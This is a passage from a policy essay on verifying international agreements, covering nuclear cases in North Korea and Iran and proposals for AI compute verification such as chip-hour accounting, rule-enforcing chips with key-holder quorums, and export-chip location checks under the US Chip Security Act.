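If *L* is zero, cheating is worthwhile unless detection and response are both certain. Suppose inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations but governments respond to only 10 per cent of those. The penalty would then have to be about ten times the gain to deter cheating. Perfect detection would lower the required penalty only to nine times the gain, whereas raising the chance of a response to 50 per cent would lower it to about 1.2 times, even if inspectors still missed one violation in ten.

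Iklé had several reasons to expect a low *r*. The injured country might not want to endanger long-term policies it cared about more than one violation. The public around the world soon forgets violations, and a violator can exploit the weaknesses of international organizations. A country that punishes a violation effectively may also have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

### North Korea: early detection, late response

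North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, on one occasion in 1990. The inspectors checked this by measuring americium in their samples. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, and separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples indicated several separations over several years.

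In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, thought sanctions had been instrumental in getting North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. Detection therefore helped bring about a freeze that lasted eight years. But the deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty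 in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea kept its weapons.

More than thirteen years passed between the inspectors' demand for access and North Korea's first nuclear test. Better instruments might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had hidden, but governments already knew its declaration was false. They lacked a response that they were willing to carry out and that North Korea couldn't withstand. An attack might have started a war in which Seoul, within range of North Korean artillery, would have suffered terribly.

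Many governments also had little at stake. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's. In 2001, looking back over four decades, he found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime.

### Iran: good reports and renewed sanctions

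The Iranian case shows the opposite failure, in which a weaker country kept its side of a deal and a stronger one left. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Among other limits, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the level needed for a weapon. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments, although it slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water twice in 2016.

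In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement and began restoring American sanctions. He objected that some of the agreement's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Inspecting Iran's enrichment plants could not have resolved these objections, because they were about the agreement's terms.

The agreement included an ingenious answer to Iklé's question. If a party reported serious non-performance to the Security Council, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and none could use its veto to protect Iran. But Iran had no comparable way to penalize the United States, and its main remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments.

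Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and then exceeded them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and restricting inspections. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate obligation to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and in November its inspectors still could not verify what had happened to it.

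Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in September 2025, though Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. By then, ten years after the agreement, inspectors knew much less about Iran's uranium than they had while the deal was working. Verification had given them reliable evidence that Iran was complying, but that evidence did not keep the United States in the deal.

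### Plans for verifying an AI agreement

Several groups have designed ways to verify compliance with a future AI treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other. The plan would show each government where the other's AI chips were, whether known data centres were training models above an agreed size, and whether test results came from the right model. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, but many of the more private methods need years of research.

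One of those methods is to account for how chip time is used. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how it used 70 million of them, the remaining 2 million are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 50 million. But at that rate, the data centre would accumulate enough unexplained time for the run in 25 months, and ten such data centres working together would need only two and a half months.

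Scher and Thiergart deliberately do not focus on enforcement, and they assume that governments strongly want to cooperate. They say that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, would make verification easier because fewer governments would have to take part. They also say that an international agreement might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through export controls and good security. A country with such a lead would also have less reason to stay in an agreement it had already signed.

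*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Together they would let participating states check whether declared projects followed the rules and whether anyone was running undeclared projects, while keeping models, data and code as private as possible.

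Using several layers is sensible because each has different weaknesses. If each layer missed 30 per cent of violations independently of the others, all six together would miss about 0.07 per cent (0.3⁶), and the three that rely on people would together miss 2.7 per cent. Those three could start soonest, because the technical layers still have weaknesses that a determined state could probably exploit. But the layers might not fail independently. A government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

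Baker and colleagues say more about responding to a breach. They suggest that refusing to cooperate could count as a violation, so a state couldn't avoid blame just because direct proof was missing. They warn that verification could centralize information and power, and they want several parties to approve any enforcement action when the same equipment both monitors and enforces. They also devote an appendix to acting on ambiguous findings. These proposals are useful for restraining enforcers, but they don't give anyone a reason to take on the burden of enforcement.

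The most detailed of these designs is in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). It would record hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. The verifier could later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a separate secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the verifier.

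Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. Optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, so each side can watch the same signal but cannot alter the other's copy. The system also substitutes random numbers for parts of the traffic that could hide a secret message. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the system combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

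If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random spot checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. However, an operator could hide information in the small random variations of a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 200,000 processors could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Better methods of reproducing a model's exact output could prevent much of this leakage. The design also requires guards or sensors to ensure that no data leaves by another route, and it cannot detect a secret data centre elsewhere. When Cankaya and colleagues described the design, nobody had yet built a demonstration device.

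If a check fails, the verifier learns that the operator's account of its data is false, but perhaps not what the operator was hiding. The design doesn't cover how the verifier's government should respond.

### Many enforcers instead of one

Defenders of these plans can reply that good evidence makes a single enforcer unnecessary. If all parties to a treaty can see credible proof of a violation, many of them can respond, for example by refusing to sell chips to the violator. This would be safer than giving one government or world body the power to police the others.

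Part of this reply has good historical support. Iklé thought that evidence had to impress the public as authoritative and impartial. Roberts writes that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to build support for the claim. Many friendly governments concluded that they couldn't trust America to get its evidence right. Evidence they could check themselves would have served them better. But Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue over evidence than to act on it.

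Zero-knowledge methods can make evidence harder to share. In the interactive proofs that inspired the warhead test, the verifier is convinced but can't convince anyone else, because she could have made up the record of the exchange. Marleau and colleagues point out that arms control often needs results that can convince outsiders, since other countries may want assurance that the two sides haven't colluded to fake them. Designers of an AI treaty could address this by using proofs that anyone can check, or by admitting inspectors from several rival countries.

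In North Korea's case, many states had credible evidence from an international body, but most had little reason to take on the burden of acting on it. States might have more reason to enforce an AI treaty, because a model that helped terrorists build weapons, or that escaped human control, could threaten countries everywhere. But each government would still prefer others to bear the cost of sanctions, and it might have much less than thirteen years to decide, because a forbidden training run could finish within months.

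The Iranian record is worse for the reply. Other governments believed the inspectors and acted on that belief. When the United States tried to restore UN sanctions in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members refused to support it. European governments had already set up a company to help businesses trade with Iran despite the American sanctions, but it accomplished very little because large firms couldn't risk losing access to American customers and banks. The United States lost diplomatic support because of the shared evidence, but the other governments lacked the economic power to protect Iran from American sanctions.

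The same problem would be more severe in an AI treaty whose strongest members were the United States and China. Each can veto Security Council action against itself. Automatic penalties could bypass the veto, but a country that makes its own chips and models can withstand losing access to foreign ones much better than a small country can.

Verification would work best between two powers of similar strength. If China could detect within weeks that the United States had started a forbidden training run, it could resume its own training before falling far behind, and vice versa. In Iklé's terms, early detection would reduce the gain from cheating even without a further penalty, which could make an agreement between rivals much more stable. Early detection would help less if a country had given up advanced AI in exchange for access to someone else's models, because that country would have no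 comparable programme to restart.

Some engineers would rather build chips that enforce the rules automatically than rely on governments to respond to violations. But whoever held the keys to those chips would then have the power that the treaty was supposed to share.

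## Rule-enforcing AI chips: who holds the keys

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building rules into AI chips through a mechanism called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A government can ignore an inspector's report, but it couldn't use chips that block forbidden training to train a forbidden model. The mechanism could also show that a developer was following the rules without anyone reading the developer's code or data. However, it could let whoever controlled the rules switch off a large part of the world's AI.

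### A second processor in a sealed case

Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could measure what the AI chip was doing. It could also encrypt data and sign statements with a secret key, much as in remote attestation. If somebody drilled into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the key and could blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They want the whole design open source so that rival governments can examine it.

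The firmware, the low-level software that runs the guarantee processor, determines what the processor does with its measurements. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips. With reporting firmware, each guarantee processor counts the arithmetic operations its chip performs and signs a receipt. The processors combine the receipts, and the developer gives the regulator a single signed statement, for example that the training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator doesn't learn the exact number or how the developer trained the model. Blocking firmware could use the same count to halt the training at 10²⁶ operations unless the model had passed a safety test.

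### Reporting and blocking

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that chips that only report would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power. Such chips add no direct way to restrict anyone, and the owner always knows what she is proving and can refuse.

But a government can punish a refusal, for instance by making a monthly report a condition of operating a data centre. It could then keep adding questions, as Narula fears will happen with proofs.

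Reporting chips could also become blocking chips if their owners had to install new firmware. Petrie and colleagues think the best protection would probably be to configure the chips for verification only, with no forced updates. Owners could then refuse an update that added a lock, but they could also refuse one that fixed a security flaw, and refusing that fix would make their chips' reports less trustworthy.

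Blocking has a privacy advantage. In co-author David Dalrymple's original version of the idea, chips would enforce the rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Governments would see almost nothing but still control what every chip could do. Their control would be less visible than in Bostrom's Panopticon, where cameras would remind people that somebody was in charge.

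Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone can build this version soon. A chip can't distinguish people looking for software vulnerabilities to repair from people looking for vulnerabilities to exploit. Trusting a new kind of enclosure without ever inspecting it would also be rash, and inspectors would need a register of who had the chips. So in practice, a system of blocking chips would involve some surveillance as well as the power to block.

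Blocking might also make an agreement between rival powers less stable. Aarne and Petrie compare what a government gets from keeping an agreement, which they set at 1, with what it can expect from secretly breaking it. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race, *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins. Neither side gains by breaking it as long as:

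*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below about 74 per cent. With reporting chips, the other side can drop its own restrictions as soon as it detects a violation, which keeps *p* fairly close to 50 per cent. But if one side finds a way to unlock its blocking chips, its rival's chips stay locked and *p* rises. The limit on *p* is lower when governments want more strongly to win, falling to about 56 per cent if *W* is 2. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge could make breaking an agreement look less tempting than it is.

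A binding commitment is a compromise between reporting and blocking. An owner locks her own chips into a rule for a fixed period, and the chips prove to others that she can't undo the lock. Two rivals could take turns locking a few chips at a time, so that neither had to lock all its chips before the other did. Nobody would gain the power to write rules for someone else's chips.

### Dalrymple's conditions

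The designers leave open whether the owner, a single government or a quorum of states would write the rules the chips enforce. Dalrymple, known as Davidad, is stricter about how the rules should work. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, he says no future update should ever let an authority covertly spy on the owner. He wants every core function to work even if data can enter the system but can't leave it. He also says the authority should be able to prevent certain computations, but only under policies it has disclosed, with no "secret lever" for shutting down somebody's service.

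He also wants policy updates to be possible about every ten minutes, so that the authority could respond to an AI emergency. A quorum should be able to change the quorum, so that one government could start the system and others could join later without replacing the chips. An update should also be able to permanently limit all future policies, so that governments could credibly promise never to restrict certain things.

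In one of his examples, the chips could cap the number of advanced AI agents in the world at 50,000, with permits that people could trade like taxi medallions. Whoever set that cap would have the power to decide how much work AI could do anywhere.

The ban on secret levers is a good start, but Davidad allows policies to include confidential test material. An owner might know that her model had to pass a test without knowing what the test looked for, as Apple's users found with the hidden list of images. The ten-minute updates also mean that a rule could be fully public and still take effect before any court, parliament or newspaper had time to read it. A waiting period for ordinary rules would help, but somebody would have to decide what counted as an emergency.

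Irreversible limits would do the most to restrain later governments, but Petrie and colleagues say such limits are probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" in a formal language, precisely enough for a chip to recognize one in a proposed rule. They would also have to get the lowest layer of firmware right the first time, because nobody could change it afterwards. Even if they succeeded, the people who set the rules might choose not to limit their own power.

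### What the safeguards protect

Aarne and Petrie concede that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse in many ways". They say some configurations would give the controlling governments significant power that they could use for their own ends, and they propose several safeguards.

One safeguard is to restrict any agreement to genuine threats to international security, and to write that restriction into national laws or even constitutions. Its effect would depend on who interprets the wording. "Security" is no more precise than "relevant", which the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted as covering the bulk collection of phone records.

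Another limit is to put blocking only in specialized AI chips, never in people's phones. This is valuable because it keeps the system away from private photos and messages. It would protect people less if they came to do most of their writing, research and coding with models in data centres, since a rule about those models would affect everyone who used them.

Aarne and Petrie also expect rule changes to require the consent of several states, which would make it hard for one government to use the chips against another. This requirement would protect citizens less, because the key-holders would all be governments. Nine governments that agreed on little else might all be willing to block models that helped people get around internet censorship.

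Some chips might need a licence for each device, which a government could refuse to renew. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states issue it. If there were nine such states, all nine would have to refuse before anyone lost the use of their chips. A dissident's own government could not disable her chips just by refusing a licence, although it could still send the police to unplug them. But one careless or hostile government could defeat the purpose of the licence by issuing one to a terrorist.

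Finally, they argue that governments are unlikely to adopt anything like this unless they think AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they will impose some kind of oversight anyway. FlexHEG could make that oversight more private and share it among more countries. This is persuasive if the alternative is soldiers in data centres. However, Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to come from companies protecting their models and from American export controls, with international control following later. The means of control could therefore exist well before governments agreed they needed it, and whoever first held the keys would have to choose to share control.

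In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) wants authorities to record every licence and enforcement action in a log that independent auditors can examine. Civil-society groups would have formal seats in the oversight body and could challenge its decisions before independent reviewers. This would give citizens somewhere to take complaints. But if a civil-liberties group held one of nine keys and a new rule needed six signatures, the governments holding the other keys could always outvote it.

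### Six signatures out of nine

With nine key-holders and a threshold of six, any six can impose a rule on the other three, and any four can block one. In general, if a rule needs *k* signatures out of *n*, the number of refusals needed to block it is:

*n* − *k* + 1

(Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If three of nine refuse, the other six can still sign.)

A majority could badly harm an outvoted country by writing a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly there, or by trying to force the country to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto. In their preferred design, a small group of "approvers" must all sign each new rule. No approver can then have a rule imposed on it, but the rules can only be as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Smaller countries would have no say unless they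 shared a key as a bloc.

A quorum that can change its own membership is less secure than it looks. Suppose nine governments hold the keys and can change the membership by a two-thirds vote. Six of them could expel the other three. Four of the remaining six could then expel two, three of the remaining four could expel one, and two of the last three could expel the other. After these four votes, two governments would hold all the keys. This would take 40 minutes if membership changes took effect every ten minutes.

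Governments that foresaw this would refuse to take part in the first vote, but then they would be protected by their foresight rather than by the cryptography. Requiring a unanimous vote for any change of membership would stop the expulsions, but the other members could then never remove a government after a coup.

### When nobody signs

A chip's owner controls which signals reach it and could block an order to stop, so the only reliable off-switch is a permission that expires. Rules would expire too, so that owners had to install the latest ones. Each firmware version might last three months, and a chip would lock down if its owner hadn't installed a new version by then.

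The effect of refusing to sign new rules depends on whether the old ones expire. If the old rules stay in force until the key-holders agree on replacements, four objectors out of nine preserve the status quo. If the rules expire and the chips stop working, the same four can shut down the industry. Where every key-holder must sign, a single one can cause the shutdown and demand concessions for its signature. A government that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable everyone else's.

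Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a smaller number of signatures extend the current version. The choice of that number involves a tradeoff:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Fewest key-holders who can stop the chips | Fewest who can keep the old rules going |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 9 |

If one signature is enough, no signatory can extract concessions from the others by refusing to sign. But a government could then agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could prove which version they were running, but the government could avoid checks on some of them by claiming they had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices holding the signing keys could number every signature, so that no government could secretly approve two conflicting versions.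 They leave the details to further research.

Chips could also fall back on a permanent set of basic permissions when their rules expired. Small clusters of chips with slow connections to the outside world could run anything, and larger ones could run models that the authorities had already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. An outvoted country would lose its most advanced AI research but keep most of its everyday computing. However, because nobody could revoke these permissions, nobody could correct a mistake in them, such as the approval of a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

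Gomes recommends sunset clauses, under which rules lapse unless the authorities renew them. An expiring licence has the opposite default, because the chip stops working if negotiators fail to agree. Officials have to keep renewing both, but only a sunset clause requires them to justify their control over other people.

### A pause for everyone or no one

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a much simpler switch in January 2025. His post *d/acc: one year later*, which Coinlive summarized, recommends making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. It also proposes a global "soft pause" on industrial AI hardware, which would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Each authorization would cover all the devices or none.

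The all-or-nothing rule protects well against selective abuse. If devices were licensed individually, a government could shut down an opposition newspaper's AI service and leave its own running. With Buterin's signatures, the three bodies could not stop the newspaper's chips without also stopping the government's, and they would not need to know who owned the chips or how they were being used.

If one company broke a safety rule, the signers could use the switch against it only by stopping hospitals, banks and every other company too, so they would probably do nothing. A pause would also favor any country with a large stock of older or secret chips outside the system, which could carry on while its rivals waited.

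All three signatures are necessary, so any one body can stop everything. That may be sensible in an emergency, when waiting for a second opinion could be disastrous. But a body could also threaten to withhold its signature until governments gave it something it wanted, or fail to sign by accident, as when a lost key voided the cryptographers' election. If each body had a 0.1 per cent chance of missing any given week, independently of the others, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be:

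1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14%

If two of the three signatures were enough, the chance of an accidental shutdown would fall to about 0.016 per cent. A pause would then require two bodies to agree, and a government that wanted to prevent one would have to win over two of the three. Giving the chips a few weeks' grace before they stopped would also reduce accidents, but it would delay an urgent pause.

### The lock may come before the quorum

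*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Governments can already inspect data centres, monitor their power consumption and restrict chip exports. FlexHEG reports and hardware off-switches are both two steps below "currently deployable", at "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes.

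Requiring several parties to approve a training run is in the lowest category, "speculative". Ansari found no prototype, although checking several signatures is not hard. Designers have yet to settle who would choose the signatories, how they would manage their keys or what would happen if one didn't respond. On this assessment, the technology for stopping chips is closer to completion than the arrangements for sharing control of them. A government that wanted to act quickly might deploy the off-switch with a single key and promise to add the others later.

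Neither is likely to arrive quickly. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the work had started in April 2026, they would become common between late 2031 and 2034. By then it may be harder to make anyone adopt them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so, as Gomes points out, the plan depends on very few companies cooperating. That concentration also makes the plan possible, because a country that can make advanced chips by itself can leave out the guarantee processor. China is investing heavily to gain that ability.

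Whoever makes the guarantee processors could also sabotage them. Ansari thinks even a powerful state would struggle to tamper with thousands of finished chips one at a time, and is more worried about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which could affect an entire production run. Aarne and Petrie would put inspectors in the factories and thoroughly test about one device in 1,000. If a batch contained 1,000 sabotaged devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But a spy might need only one sabotaged device to copy a powerful model, and the chance of testing that device would be 0.1 per cent.

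Aarne and Petrie suggest that if rival blocs don't trust each other's factories, each could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock down if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then falsify a report alone. But a bloc that had hidden a flaw in its own processors to make them disagree on command could stop every device in the world, so one bloc would again hold a veto, this time through the hardware.

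Older chips are another gap. Gomes accepts that they would keep running outside the system for years, but compares this to the gradual phasing out of leaded petrol. If all new chips comply, the uncontrolled share of computing power shrinks. For example, if the world's AI computing power doubled every year, the old chips would provide an eighth of the total after three years.

The comparison somewhat understates the danger, because leaded petrol doesn't become more potent with age. The danger from old chips depends on what they can do, not their share of the total, and better methods let the same chips do more. If methods improve threefold each year, the rate Davidson and colleagues cite, a model that needs 27,000 old chips today would need 1,000 in three years. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this problem is inevitable.

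Locating a chip requires much less new technology than judging what it is doing. Ansari rates location-estimating software as "near-term". The American Chip Security Act concerns this narrower task, with one government making the rules.

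## Location checks on exported AI chips: the United States, China and Nvidia

The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips sold abroad haven't reached places the US government forbids, especially China. No other hardware check on AI has come as close to becoming law, but Congress was still debating the act on 3 December 2026. The check needs only a chip's rough location and reveals nothing about what the chip computes. Even so, China and Nvidia have objected to such controls.

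### Timing a reply

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Singapore and later wants to know whether it is still there. The chip could report its own position, but a smuggler could falsify the report. A delay-based check relies on the speed of light instead. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a fresh random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and times the reply. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

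Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* km there and back, so the chip's distance *d* from the server in kilometres must satisfy:

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. A smuggler could use a chain of radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, but the reply would still take more than 13 milliseconds.

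Indirect cables and busy routers can make a chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer than physics allows. The time limit for a reply has to suit the location. A server in Hanoi couldn't allow 10 milliseconds, because a chip in Guangzhou, only about 800 km away, could reply in that time. The server would have to be in or near the data centre and require a reply within about a millisecond.

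The check doesn't reveal to the server what the chip is computing or for whom. This protects customers' privacy but leaves a large loophole, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Singapore over the internet, and those chips will pass every check. The method also fails if someone copies a chip's secret key, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

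A missing reply is ambiguous too. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips abroad, and 1 per cent of them miss a monthly check because of repairs or network faults. If smugglers have taken 20 others, about 220 chips will not reply, and somebody will have to check in person which ones are gone.

### What the Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Secretary would also study whether to add further measures, including checking what chips are computing and changing how illicitly acquired chips work.

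Representative Bill Huizenga offered a more cautious version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) drops both of those topics from the study, although the Secretary could still examine any other method of preventing unauthorized use. Within a year, the Secretary would have to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip to a "destination of concern". A delay-based check would qualify, but so would regular inspections or an approved company's statements that it can account for all its chips. The requirements could differ by region and by company.

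The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could require designers, distributors and others to supply the information. This record would hold far more than the timing check reveals. A more private system could show officials only whether each chip had passed the check, but the amendment doesn't require one. The Secretary must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks only when developing later enhancements.

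The rules could require companies to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Companies would first get a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault, and the failed check would not switch anything off. Breaking the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act and could bring fines, prison and the loss of export privileges.

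Supporters of the Chip Security Act often overstate its safeguard against kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the amendment provides only that nothing in it may be construed to *direct* the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. The Act therefore doesn't clearly prohibit a kill switch, and another clause preserves the Secretary's powers under other laws.

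The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). In November, The Korea Times reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Act, but that the Trump administration had not endorsed it (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Lawmakers were still circulating revised wording at the end of that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The head of one advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

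### From "no backdoors" to compulsory tracking

China responded less than three months after the Act was introduced in Congress. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that the company sold in China. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors, meaning hidden ways into a chip. The experts' claim, even if true, didn't show that Nvidia had put the technology in the H20.

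Chinese law doesn't normally treat such a summons as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It later campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", arguing that attackers could exploit a built-in kill switch.

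In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that helps customers monitor their chips. Nvidia confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would work against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

The following March, a trade association to which Nvidia belongs opposed the Act's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

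A scandal then increased the pressure on Nvidia. In October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the espionage allegations unfounded. The woman was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys export-control laws. Lau and colleagues recount that Huang resigned on 12 November and that the board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump lobbied the directors.

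A week later Nvidia required "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out computing power on AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software uses reply delays and other server data to check where chips are, and covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the results will support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but hadn't disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

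A supplier made location checks a condition of selling chips to some foreign data centres before Congress had passed any law on the checks. A company in Malaysia can refuse, but it may then struggle to get the chips its business depends on.

### Three arguments about a small check

The American sponsors present verification as an alternative to broader bans. If officials can't tell where chips go after a sale, they may have to restrict sales to every country where smugglers operate. According to the Senate bill's preamble, checks could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partners. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that confidence about where chips end up would help the United States spread its AI technology worldwide.

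This is plausible for honest buyers in Singapore or Malaysia, but both versions of the Act only ask the Commerce Department for recommendations and don't oblige it to relax any restriction. Other measures in the same package would tighten controls. The latest draft of the AI Overwatch Act, for example, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the department also said in November it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A sponsor could fairly answer that officials won't loosen controls until the checks are working, but for now buyers are being asked to accept the checks without any promise that controls will loosen.

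Nvidia's security argument is convincing against kill switches. An attacker who stole the means to operate one could disable chips in hospitals and banks, including those of America's allies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks location verification could also create vulnerabilities in the systems that the chips power. The danger there is much smaller, because a server that only requests a signed number has no command for stopping a chip. But the software could contain flaws, and a spy who stole the Commerce Department's record would learn where other countries' most advanced AI chips are. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software makes it harder for the company to argue that checking location is unacceptable in itself.

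A timing check wouldn't reveal Chinese users' data, which China's regulator said it was protecting. The regulator's concern about foreign control is better founded. The first Senate bill proposed studying how to alter smuggled chips. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. If the United States could refuse or withdraw that licence, it would have something close to a kill switch. The Chinese government is also investing heavily in domestic chips, which gives it another reason to discourage companies from relying on American ones.

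### Perfect privacy, same rule

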